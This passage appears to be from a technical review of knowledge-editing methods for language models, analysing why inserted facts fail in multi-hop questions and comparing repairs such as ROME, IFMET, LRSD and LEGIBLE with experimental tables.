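This factor acts as a gate. It is 1 (open) when the activation matches the key k used in the edit, and close to 0 (nearly closed) when the two are unrelated. Yao and colleagues describe both ROME and WISE as having a gate that is either open or closed.

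Suppose an edit at layer 5 changes Stephen King's citizenship. In "The author of *Misery*", the activation at that layer presumably still looks like the end of a book title. If the model forms a representation of King at layer 8, layer 5 has already run. The later layers then find his citizenship as they did before the edit, and the model answers "the United States".

In some questions, the bridge entity appears early enough to reach the edited layer, but the edit may still activate only weakly. Even when the prompt contains the subject's name, rewording the rest of the prompt changes the key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* compares GPT-J's keys for the same subject in an original and a reworded prompt, over 500 edits. Their average cosine similarity falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. The match would probably be worse if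 the model had to infer King from a book title.

### Where the model looks up the second fact

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which layers of GPT-J look up the second fact. In its main example, an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when the question names Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

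The logit lens was first applied at the last token, using questions that the unedited model answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity was most readable in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the bridge entity directly, no such peak appeared before the answer. The model apparently needs a representation of a bridge entity such as Spain at the last token only when the prompt doesn't supply one.

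They tested whether the model uses that representation by removing it. They made a small change to the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, so that the bridge's tokens had the lowest score in the vocabulary. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer. Removing an unrelated token had no clear effect, and neither did removing the subject in single-hop questions, except at the input layer.

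A similar intervention on the MLP sublayers had an effect in layers 17 to 21. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that deeper MLPs look up the second fact from the bridge entity. For named subjects, they rely on Meng and colleagues, who located recall in shallower MLPs at the subject's name. The MLP experiment is hard to assess because, as described, it alters an MLP's output and measures the answer in that same output, which would not test a lookup. The caption of a companion experiment refers instead to the MLP's input, and altering that would test a lookup. Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-2 7B.

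Their behavioural results are easier to interpret. They edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, another method keyed to the subject's name, and tested it on about 300 two-hop questions where the edit changed the first hop and about 300 where it changed the second. The edited model answered 64.3% of the first set correctly and 2.9% of the second. Before the edit, the model answered 50.6% and 41.7% of the same sets correctly, scored against the original facts, so it could often answer the second type of question.

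They also tested GPT-J on 786 questions of two to four hops in which the edited facts come at the end of the chain. Before editing, it gave the old answer to 44.3% of them and happened to give the new one to 7.0%. Editing barely changed these figures, which were 41.9% and 6.5% afterward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues based their method, IFMET, on this analysis. It makes a second edit in layers 16 to 20, using two-hop sentences that end in the new object. Versions of IFMET that omit one ingredient give some further evidence about depth. Editing shallow layers with the two-hop sentences scored 15.1% on a mixed set of multi-hop questions, no better than PMET's 15.9%. Editing deep layers with single-hop sentences scored 17.7%. Only editing deep layers with two-hop sentences helped substantially. The second edit may just teach the model to output "Hartford" after sentences of that form, so these results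 don't prove that the deep layers store a general fact about Spain.

### The best depth depends on the hop

If the model looks up the second-hop fact in its late layers, an edit to a later layer should affect that lookup more often. The ROME experiments on GPT-J support this. Each ratio in the table is again two-hop accuracy divided by accuracy on a reworded direct question.

| Edited layer | Second hop edited: direct question | Second hop edited: two-hop question | Ratio, second hop edited | Ratio, first hop edited |
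|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.7% | 3.9% | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 6.7% | 9% | 25% |
| 15 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 36% | 10% |

The two ratios move in opposite directions as the edit layer changes. An edit at layer 5 comes early enough to supply a first hop but too early to affect most second hops, and the reverse is true at layer 20. Even the best depth gives only 10.0% on second-hop edits, about 36 of 359 questions, because deep edits are so sensitive to wording.

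Yao and colleagues found a similar reversal between methods. With WISE, which edits a late layer, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 67% of questions with an edited second hop and 50% of those with an edited first hop. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 34% and 8%. With ROME at layer 5, accuracy was higher for first-hop edits, but the gap was smaller on Qwen (11% versus 8%) than on Llama (17% versus 8%). So the depth of an edit matters in several models, but more in some than in others.

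### When the edit is too strong

With a first-hop edit, the subject's name is in the prompt, so the gate opens, and the edit can then override the next step. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early example in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. Working with small models such as GPT-2 medium, they identified the "circuit" for a fact by removing connections between components and keeping those the answer depended on. Some of the attention heads in these circuits, called mover heads, carry information from the subject to the last token.

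In one example, an edit changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China. The unedited model could name the currency and the capital of Mugler's home country. The edited model answered "China" to both questions, and the mover head that had extracted the second-hop answer now extracted "China". However, the unedited model also answered correctly when the question omitted the first-hop wording. It may have been using a shortcut from Mugler to the answer, so the example doesn't clearly show an edit interrupting two-hop reasoning.

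*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* measures the effect more systematically. After each first-hop edit, it removes the first-hop answer from the model's candidates and checks whether the correct final answer then ranks first. For edits at layer 5, this raises the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, so in 30% of those 121 cases only the first-hop answer had ranked above the correct one. The share is 39% at layer 10, 27% at layer 15 and 7% at layer 20, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

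This gives a simple test for the skater's question. If the model answers "Latvia" and ranks "Latvian" second, the second hop has probably run, and its result is just ranked below the new country. The same check on the unedited model shows how often the correct language would rank second anyway.

When the inserted fact is the second hop, a model that overproduces the new object looks successful, because that object is the correct answer. This complicates Shi's result that plain fine-tuning does well on questions that end in the new object, since the same models lost most of their correct answers about the same relation for other subjects. Those errors may not all be the new object, but a model that answers "Latvia" when asked about the author of *Misery* might give the same answer about the author of *The Hobbit*.

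Copying a ROME edit into several layers raises the same doubt. With copies in six layers, GPT-J correctly answered 39.8% of questions with an edited second hop. But on a separate set of 100 edits, the share of related subjects for which it still ranked the true object above the inserted one fell from 76% to 17%. Some of the extra correct answers may therefore come from an edit that takes effect for almost any subject.

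### Second hops that fail without an edit

A model can also fail to use a second fact that it learned in pre-training. Yao and colleagues studied two-hop questions whose hops the unedited models could answer separately, and sorted them into three groups. In the first, the model answers the two-hop question correctly. In the second, it fails, but correctly answers another question that reaches the same bridge through a different first hop and asks for the same second fact. In the third, it fails on every question that shares that bridge and second fact. The table shows how often Patchscopes found each item.

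| Model | Group | Bridge, at bridge position | Bridge, at last token | Second relation, at last token | Answer, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 63% | 68% | 67% | 57% |
| | Fails here, works elsewhere | 75% | 60% | 49% | 23% |
| | Fails everywhere | 49% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 71% | 53% | 76% | 71% |
| | Fails here, works elsewhere | 74% | 64% | 75% | 39% |
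| | Fails everywhere | 47% | 19% | 45% | 25% |

When the second fact works in other questions, the bridge entity usually reaches the last token but the answer often doesn't form, which is consistent with a weak signal. When the fact fails in every question, the bridge entity rarely reaches the last token, which is consistent with propagation failure.

This explanation was tested by moving hidden states between layers and token positions. Back-patching tended to help more in the second group, while copying a state from the bridge position to the last token usually helped more in the third. The difference between the groups is more informative than the rescue rates themselves, because searching over layers may inflate those rates. A fact with very few test questions could end up in the third group by chance.

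The sorting itself is useful for an inserted fact and doesn't require access to activations. A researcher can ask for the citizenship of the author of *Misery*, the author of *Carrie* and the father of the novelist Joe Hill, who are all the same person, Stephen King. If the edited model answers "Latvia" to some of these questions but not to similar ones about other people, the inserted fact can serve as a second hop, and the failures depend on how the question describes King.

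### A model trained from scratch

It is hard to know which facts a pre-trained model's training text combined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the IFMET team) avoided this problem by generating all the training data for a small eight-layer transformer. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000. They trained the model on every fact separately and on 273,600 two-hop questions. These questions used 38,000 of the facts, so the model saw the other 2,000 only as single facts.

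They then tested new two-hop questions of four types:

| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also in two-hop questions | Also in two-hop questions | 100% |
| Only as a single fact | Also in two-hop questions | Over 80% |
| Also in two-hop questions | Only as a single fact | Near 0% |
| Only as a single fact | Only as a single fact | Near 0% |

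The model first memorised its training questions. At that stage, the final answer was readable even when the bridge entity was not clearly formed. The model learned to answer new questions of the first type much later, and those of the second type later still.

Their entity patching, which replaces the bridge state with one for the same entity from a different fact, helps explain this order. Replacement states from facts that also appeared in two-hop questions began to work as the model improved on the first type of question. States from facts seen only on their own began to work later, as it improved on the second type. By then the model represented an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, so an unfamiliar first hop was no longer a serious obstacle.

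The last two types fail because training on a single fact prepares the upper layers only to output a finished answer, not to look one up from an internal entity. On single facts, a linear map fitted on other examples predicts the model's final state almost perfectly from its state at layer 5. The same kind of map does much worse on two-hop questions, because at layer 5 the model still has to look up the second fact.

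An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues supports this interpretation. They blocked attention from the last token to the entity's position, three layers at a time. On single facts, blocking the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking layers 6 to 8 made little difference. On two-hop questions, blocking the lower layers had almost no effect, while blocking layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy close to zero.

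The model can perform second hops and stores all 40,000 facts, but 2,000 of them are missing from the layers that perform those hops.

### How far this applies to pre-trained models

Fine-tuning experiments show a similar pattern. Balesni and colleagues' models could not combine two separately learned new facts in a single pass, but Llama 3 8B had some success when only the first fact was new. These results match the table's fourth and second rows, respectively, although the accuracy is much lower than in the small model.

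Facts from pre-training behave differently. Bridge replacement restored much of the second hop in Shi's unedited models. Yao and colleagues replaced the bridge entity at the last token, and the answer changed accordingly in 85% of cases on Llama-3-8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B. In a question about a country's currency, for example, they replaced France with China. The later layers of these models can evidently look up many facts about entities that the prompt doesn't name.

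One likely reason is that ordinary text mentions a well-known fact in many ways, some of which require the model to work out who or what the sentence is about. Real facts also follow patterns, such as the link between a country and its language, whereas the small model's facts are random. Yao and colleagues' third group suggests a different bottleneck in pre-trained models, where the bridge often doesn't reach the last token.

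Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained models with their proposed remedy, a looped design, on natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. These models could answer many questions of all four types. The remedy is therefore not limited to invented symbols, but this result doesn't show that an ordinary pre-trained model fails for the same reason as the small one.

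Results from the small model probably apply better to inserted facts than to old ones, because an inserted fact may occur in only seven training sentences, none of which uses it as a second hop. One important difference is that the small model's upper layers had no earlier version of the 2,000 missing facts to fall back on. An edited model's later layers may still look up King's original citizenship, which would explain why GPT-J kept giving the old answer.

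### Telling the two failures apart

A model can fail because the question never activates the edit or because the second hop cannot run on an internal representation, and the two failures look the same from outside. In both cases, the model answers "Latvia" when the question names King and fails when it only describes him. In both, the new fact may sit in layers that finish before a representation of King forms. The failures differ in whether the later layers can look up anyone's citizenship, and King's in particular, when the prompt doesn't name the person.

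The easiest test is to ask the unedited model the same two-hop question. This baseline is more informative about a single question here than it was for the skater, because the edit leaves the bridge and both relations unchanged. If the model answered "the United States" before the edit and still does, its second hop probably works and the edit was not activated. Since "the United States" is also an easy guess for an author, the test works better with people whose countries are harder to guess. Biran and colleagues' method of deleting part of the question can help rule out shortcuts. If the unedited model also fails, it may be unable to perform the second hop, but the researcher first has to check that the model represents King at "Misery".

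Comparing the probability of "Latvia" before and after the edit is useful even if the answer stays the same. An unchanged probability suggests that the edit was inactive. A probability that clearly rises but stays below that of "the United States" suggests that the edit was active but too weak.

For a ROME edit, the researcher can measure how strongly the edit activates by calculating g at every token of the two-hop question. If g is near 1 at King's name in the direct question but near 0 throughout "The author of *Misery* is a citizen of", the gate stayed closed in the two-hop question. For AlphaEdit, which changes several layers, the size of the weight change multiplied by the activation gives a similar measure.

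The researcher can then manually add the edit's full contribution, v − Wk, to the MLP output at "Misery" in the edited layer.

| Result after opening the gate | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| "Latvia", but only when the question asks about citizenship | The edit works at this position, and the question had failed to activate it |
| "Latvia", whatever the question asks | The added vector forces the word out, so the test is uninformative |
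| Still the old country | The later layers use another source for the fact |
| No sensible country, before or after the edit | The second hop may be unable to run on an internal representation |

The second row needs its own control, such as the prompt "The author of *Misery* is married to", because ROME optimizes v to make the model output "Latvia". Fine-tuning has no comparable gate, so the most useful comparison there is with other authors. If the model also outputs "Latvia" as the country of citizenship for the author of *The Hobbit*, its correct answer about the author of *Misery* is not good evidence that it retrieved the fact about King.

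## Choosing a repair from the diagnosis

The table gives a different first repair to try for each diagnosis. Each repair changes the model or its training text. The inserted fact is the skater's citizenship, except in the third row, where it is Stephen King's.

| Diagnosis | What the tests found | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Storage failure | No reworded direct question brings up "Latvia" | Fine-tune on more varied statements of the fact |
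| Second hop fails by itself | The model can't name the official language of Latvia | Teach the model that fact too |
| Retrieval failure, fact is the second hop | The edit stays inactive when the question only describes King | Write the fact into deeper or several layers, or fine-tune instead |
| Retrieval failure, fact is the first hop | Latvia is missing at the bridge position, and supplying it there rescues the answer | Train the bridge state to match the model's representation of Latvia |
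| Use failure, entity in the wrong layers | Latvia appears late or at another token, and moving that state helps more than the controls do | Align the middle layers with the late ones |
| Use failure, later layers can't start from an internal entity | Supplying Latvia at the bridge doesn't help, though the model knows its language | Retrain the upper layers, or reuse layers in a loop |
| No insertion failure left | The edited model scores at its own-knowledge baseline | Let the model reason in steps |

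None of the studies behind these pairings sorted failures by diagnosis and then tried several repairs on each group, so most of the pairings are informed guesses.

### More varied training text

A model that completes its training sentence but fails on reworded questions probably needs to see the fact in more forms. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. After plain LoRA fine-tuning, these models answered 48% to 53% of direct questions about the new facts. With CaKE's larger training text, they answered 72% to 85%.

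Yao and colleagues found an even larger difference on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 35% of the single-hop questions in its chains after plain fine-tuning and 91% after CaKE. On Llama 3 70B, both methods reached about 93%, so variety may matter less for large models.

CaKE's text contains both paraphrases and practice questions, and these comparisons don't show which of them helps. Shi's results suggest that paraphrases are enough for storage, since the edit sentence and six paraphrases gave 97% to 100% recall without practice questions. But Shi didn't test fine-tuning without paraphrases, so we don't know how much the paraphrases contributed.

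Yao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 61% of one set of multi-hop questions correctly with CaKE, compared with 25% with plain fine-tuning. The plainly fine-tuned model could rarely answer the single hops, so much of the gain may come from repairing storage. When Shi gave the baseline six paraphrases, CaKE led by only four points on a set of two-hop questions (75% against 71%).

### Deeper and repeated edits

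When the inserted fact is the second hop, a ROME-style edit in the early layers usually stays inactive. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* proposes Redundant Editing, which computes a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and applies them all together. An edit in a later layer can then take effect even if the bridge entity forms after the first edited layer.

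| Layers edited in GPT-J | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% | 620.9 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% | 461.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% | 387.7 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 16.8% | 255.2 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% | 289.8 |

Specificity is the share of related subjects for which the model still prefers the true object to the inserted one. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's output, and a low value means repetitive text. With six copies, average two-hop accuracy rises from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain comes from second-hop edits, and accuracy on first-hop edits falls, so this method is unsuitable for a fact that will only serve as a first hop.

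IFMET, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, adds a second edit, in deep layers, to the one in shallow layers. When GPT-J answered without step-by-step reasoning, IFMET raised its accuracy on 3,000 multi-hop questions from 11.2% to 23.0%. The improvement was largest where the edited fact came at the end of the chain (6.5% to 33.4%), which fits the diagnosis. Both edits are necessary, since without the shallow one the model gave the new fact on only 66.6% of direct questions, compared with 99.6% for the full method.

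IFMET needs a suitable two-hop sentence for every fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues built these training sentences from facts in the benchmark, so the sentences may resemble the test questions.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) chooses which layers to edit by tracing individual neurons. It looks for "value" neurons, which are MLP neurons that directly raise the probability of the answer, and for earlier "query" neurons that activate them. It then edits the layers where both kinds are most important. ACE scored 46.5% on GPT-J and 58.2% on Qwen3-8B, while PMET, the editing method it builds on, scored 37.0% and 20.8%.

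These gains look smaller against the strongest alternative for each model, which was MEMIT on GPT-J (38.6%) and ROME on Qwen3-8B (28.8%). When only one fact in the chain had changed, GPT-J did better with MEMIT (64.3%) than with ACE (45.3%). The prompts used step-by-step reasoning, so the scores don't show whether the model can combine the facts in a single pass. Yang, Fan and colleagues list layers 28 to 30 of GPT-J among the important value layers, but GPT-J has only 28 layers, so their account of where the edits belong needs checking.

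Zhao and colleagues trace connections between components. Their method, MCircKE, runs the model on a multi-hop prompt and on a corrupted version about a different subject. It then scores each connection e:

score(e) = (activation in the original run − activation in the corrupted run) × average gradient between the two runs

MCircKE keeps the few thousand highest-scoring connections and trains a LoRA only on the components they join. On GPT-2 Large, it answered 50.4% of multi-hop questions, compared with 35.0% for CaKE and 24.1% for plain LoRA. Its lead over CaKE was much smaller on GPT-J (59.3% against 56.3%). Each fact needs its own trace. However, circuits for different facts overlap more than chance would predict, so reusing them might save computation. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

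It makes sense to try ordinary fine-tuning before any of these methods, since it doesn't depend on the subject's name appearing in the prompt. It does well on questions that end in the new object, but the model needs to be tested on other subjects in case it outputs that object too often.

### Aligning the middle layers with the late ones

If a usable representation of the new entity exists only in late layers, training can try to produce it earlier. Dai and colleagues developed layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD) for this purpose. It adds a term to the usual training loss for every token of the subject's name:

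loss = answer loss + λ · mean of ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle is the state halfway through the network, and h_late the state three quarters of the way through. Training treats h_late as a fixed target, so the extra term changes only the layers up to the middle. The method uses no multi-hop questions and requires no patching after training.

With λ = 1, accuracy on Dai and colleagues' two-hop questions rose from 0.096 to 0.187 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.085 to 0.166 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It rose less on two Llama models, from 0.089 to 0.106 with 1 billion parameters and from 0.132 to 0.157 with 3 billion. Recall of the trained facts fell only slightly, from 0.995 to 0.978 on Qwen2.5-3B.

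In a pilot experiment, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 0.102 to 0.153, which fits the idea that the gain comes from moving late information earlier. But pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked just as well (0.159), so some of the benefit may come from making the layers more alike, whichever of them holds the fact. Aligning the tokens just before the subject's name had no effect, so the token position does matter.

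LRSD did worse than plain fine-tuning in Shi's tests. On the 213 questions whose bridge is the new object, LRSD scored 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.11 on Llama-3-8B and 0.25 on Qwen3-8B, while fine-tuning scored 0.30 on all three. Model size could help explain this, since Dai and colleagues tested LRSD on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Shi used models of 7 to 8 billion. Dai and colleagues also scored more strictly, requiring the whole output to match an answer.

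The most important difference is probably that Dai and colleagues also taught the models the second hop, while Shi relied on the models already knowing it. In Shi's test, after LRSD, Llama-3-8B could answer only 7% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right. A model that has lost so much will also have lost many second-hop facts, even if it identifies the bridge entity correctly. Dai and colleagues' test could not reveal such damage, because all the facts it needed were in the training data.

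The loss term may cause the damage. In Dai and colleagues' models, the relative distance between the two layers fell from 0.34–0.71 to about 0.001, so the layers in between changed almost nothing at the subject's name. If the same happens for other names, the model loses whatever those layers normally contribute. A smaller loss weight might be safer, and Qwen2.5-3B still improved to 0.138 with λ = 0.1, but Shi tested only λ = 1. Shi's result is therefore good evidence against using LRSD in this form, but weak evidence against the diagnosis behind it.

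### Reusing layers in a loop

Sharing weights between layers is another repair, suited to models whose upper layers never learned to look up facts from an internal entity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed their eight-layer model so that the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. The top layers can then use any fact stored in the bottom layers. On questions whose second fact had appeared only by itself in training, accuracy rose from near zero to 97% when the first fact had also appeared in two-hop questions, and to 84% when it had not. On natural-language questions of these two types, the weight-sharing models scored between 62% and 79%.

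Sharing weights forces the model to represent an internal entity much like one that the prompt names. The cosine similarity between the bridge state at layer 5 and the named entity's state at layer 1 was 0.81 in the looped model and close to zero in the standard model. A loop doesn't guarantee success, since the looped model Fu and colleagues trained still needed a cleaner entity vector between its two passes.

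This repair requires training a new model, so it is more relevant to designing future models than to the skater's fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' other remedy trains only the upper layers, on facts presented as hidden states. It would be easier to adapt to an existing model, but they tested it only on their small model.

### Training the bridge to match the new entity

If bridge replacement rescues the answer, training can try to make the model produce a similar state by itself. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, fine-tunes on the same sentences as before and adds two terms:

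loss = answer loss + w · (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(Latvia)‖² / ‖e(Latvia)‖²

L_keep = mean over other people of ‖h_edited − h_unedited‖² / ‖h_unedited‖²

The description is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h(description) is the state at its last token. The target e(Latvia) is the reference state from "This is about Latvia" in the unedited model. L_read pulls h(description) towards e(Latvia). L_keep holds the states for the same kind of phrase about three other people where they were before the edit. Shi set w to 3 and applied both terms at a single layer, which was layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

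Given a template such as "The capital of {} is", the model generates a noun for the answer's role ("capital"), and Shi builds the descriptions from that noun. Training includes no two-hop questions. One edit takes about 11 seconds on a large GPU that trains eight edits at once.

| Test | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 bridge questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 with the model's own facts |
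| Same questions, Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.51 with the model's own facts |
| Same questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.52 with the model's own facts |
| Same questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.61 with the model's own facts |
| RippleEdits questions with the new object as bridge, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.31 with CaKE |
| Balesni and colleagues' fictional people, Llama-3-8B | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.67 when the question names the entity |

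LEGIBLE also beats the own-knowledge baseline under strict scoring, though the scores are lower (0.50 against 0.35 on Qwen2.5-7B). About a quarter of the test questions contain a description from training word for word. LEGIBLE scored 0.69 on the rest.

A model can reason better from an inserted fact than from its own knowledge, probably because the unedited model often forms a weak bridge state too. Shi tested this by using LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second hops were absent from training rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 0.57. LEGIBLE therefore seems to repair a weakness that the insertion didn't cause, so it is also useful for facts the model already knows.

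The choice of target state strongly affects the score. Shi changed only the target and kept the loss, layer and weight the same. Pulling the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new entity scored 0.22 to 0.23, towards the entity's input vector 0.25 to 0.27, and towards an unrelated entity 0.15 to 0.23. All three scored below plain fine-tuning. A state from a prompt in which the model is about to copy the entity's name scored higher (0.49 to 0.67), presumably because that state also represents the entity.

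The best layer for training differs from the best layer for patching. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the bridge stops working after about layer 10, yet training works better at layer 24 than at layer 10. Training at layer 24 also changes the layers below it. When Shi trained at layer 10, the bridge drifted away from the new entity again in later layers.

### Practice questions and self-distillation

CaKE's exercises are meant to make the model use the new fact, but they don't improve its reasoning about the new object when that object is the bridge. Shi measured 0.27, 0.34 and 0.31 on the three models, about the same as plain fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the exercises don't require the model to recall anything about the new object. The page-number exercise supplies the second fact by giving each country's page in the prompt. In another exercise, three people wear different colours and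 the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so the new object is the answer.

Adding CaKE's text to other repairs gives similar results. With MCircKE on GPT-2 Large, it raised accuracy on direct questions from 64.9% to 73.2% but lowered two-hop accuracy from 67.9% to 54.1%. With LEGIBLE on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the score on the mixed set of two-hop questions from 0.83 to 0.87 but lowered the bridge score from 0.71 to 0.64. The text seems to help the model state the new fact more than reason from it, although MCircKE did better on four-hop questions with the extra text.

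Shi tested Gao and colleagues' version of self-distillation, in which the model writes about five multi-hop questions for each new object and answers them with the new fact in the prompt. It then trains on those answers without the prompt. This raised bridge accuracy to 0.34 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 on the other two models, slightly better than fine-tuning but well below the own-knowledge baseline.

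### Reasoning in steps

Step-by-step reasoning avoids the problem without changing any weights, because it turns each hop into a direct question. It should also help in the Stephen King case, since an edit that depends on his name should activate once the model writes it.

The benefit of reasoning in steps depends on the model. On Dai and colleagues' biomedical questions, it raised accuracy from 0.078 to 0.132 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.114 to 0.288 on the 3B model, and from 0.124 to 0.390 on the 7B model. The 3B score is well above LRSD's 0.187 on the same model. On GPT-J, after a PMET edit to the end of the chain, reasoning in steps raised accuracy only from 6.5% to 11.9%.

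For a capable model, this is probably the best first choice if longer answers are acceptable. It can't help if the model doesn't produce the new fact in the first step, and Yao and colleagues note that errors in intermediate steps still occur.

### Damage to other facts

A repair can raise two-hop accuracy and still make the model worse overall. Shi took other questions that the unedited models had answered correctly and measured how many the edited models still got right. Each cell gives the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

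| Method | Bridge questions answered | Facts kept, same relation | Facts kept, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.65 / 0.75 |
| CaKE | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Self-distillation | 0.34 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.73 |
| LRSD | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.07 / 0.47 |
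| LEGIBLE | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.79 / 0.92 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.92 |

LEGIBLE does less damage than the other fine-tuning methods, but the model still loses a third to a half of its other facts about the same relation. Teaching it one skater's citizenship could make it give wrong answers about many other people's citizenship. Much of the protection comes from the L_keep term. In an earlier version of the method on Llama-3-8B, removing that term reduced the share of same-relation facts kept from 0.30 to 0.08.

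Protecting more people during training helps further. On a separate set of 100 cases, raising the number of protected people from 3 to 30 increased the share of same-relation facts kept from 0.64 to 0.80. Bridge accuracy didn't fall, though only 27 of those cases tested it.

If the inserted fact will only serve as a first hop and it matters that the model's other answers stay unchanged, AlphaEdit may be the better choice. But AlphaEdit fails when the fact is the second hop, and a developer often can't know in advance which questions users will ask.

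General benchmarks can miss this damage. Yao and colleagues found that CaKE only lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 63.8 to 63.0, but Shi found that the same method kept only a quarter of that model's facts about the edited relation. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that MCircKE changed scores on two general benchmarks by 0.10 and 0.24 percentage points, which is weak evidence that the model kept related facts, such as other people's citizenship.

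### Does the diagnosis predict the repair?

Yao and colleagues argue that locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it. They cite Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed in layers other than those where the fact was located, along with similar work by Chang and colleagues.

Whether the depth of a ROME edit matters seems to depend on what counts as success. For direct questions in their original wording, depth hardly matters. GPT-J ranks the new object above the old one in 100% of cases after an edit at layer 5 and in 94% after an edit at layer 20. But two-hop accuracy for first-hop edits falls steeply between the same layers. Hase and colleagues' finding can therefore hold for direct recall without applying to multi-hop questions.

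Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether tracing helps. They trained either the traced connections or one of three alternatives in GPT-2 Large, using 1,000 cases. The last column shows multi-hop accuracy divided by direct accuracy.

| Part of the model trained | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced connections | 73.2% | 67.7% | 93% |
| Everything | 61.4% | 39.3% | 64% |
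| All MLP sublayers | 58.9% | 26.0% | 44% |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4% | 15.1% | 57% |

The random control is weaker than it appears, because those models could seldom state the new fact at all. The ratios partly correct for this, and the traced connections still do better on them. But Zhao and colleagues built the tracing prompt from the chain of facts in the test case, so their result shows only that tracing can help with a question the developer already has in mind, not that tracing one question about the skater would improve the answers to others.

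The evidence from ACE is less useful. Yang, Fan and colleagues skipped editing some of the layers they had identified, and accuracy fell by up to 40% in relative terms. They didn't try moving those edits to randomly chosen layers, so accuracy may have fallen only because they made fewer edits.

Shi's results support a link between the state of the bridge and the success of a repair. The correlation between the two is 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.84 and 0.89 across 14 trained variants of each of the other models. Because these variants include LEGIBLE, comparing AlphaEdit with LEGIBLE at a very low weight (w = 0.1) is more convincing. With both methods, the bridge is closer to the new entity in about two thirds of the relevant layers, and they score almost the same (0.53 and 0.51) although they change the model in completely different ways.

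The layer matters less than the representation. LEGIBLE scored 0.57 to 0.59 when Shi applied it at layer 10 instead of layer 24, still nearly twice the score of plain fine-tuning, whereas using the wrong target at the right layer brought no improvement. These results fit Hase and colleagues' finding better than the rule that an edit must go where the fact is located.

However, the correlation compares the bridge state after a repair with accuracy after the same repair. It doesn't show that a researcher can use a reading taken before the repair to choose between methods. To test that, a researcher could sort failed questions by whether a late state from the edited model carries the new entity into the unedited model, and then apply both LRSD and LEGIBLE to every question. If the diagnosis helps in choosing a repair, LRSD should do better relative to LEGIBLE on questions where the transfer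 works than on those where it fails. Both methods would need the same protection for other facts, or the damage from LRSD could hide the difference.

### A working procedure

1. Run the four checks that need only the model's answers. If longer answers are acceptable and the model succeeds when it reasons in steps, there may be no need to change the weights again.
2. If direct questions fail, add paraphrases and repeat these checks before examining any hidden states.
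3. If the inserted fact is the first hop, supply the new entity at the bridge position, with an unrelated entity as a control. A rescue favours training the bridge state. If the inserted fact is the second hop, compare questions that name its subject with questions that only describe it.
4. Apply the repair, choosing its layers and weights on other edits. Protect several subjects of the same relation during training.
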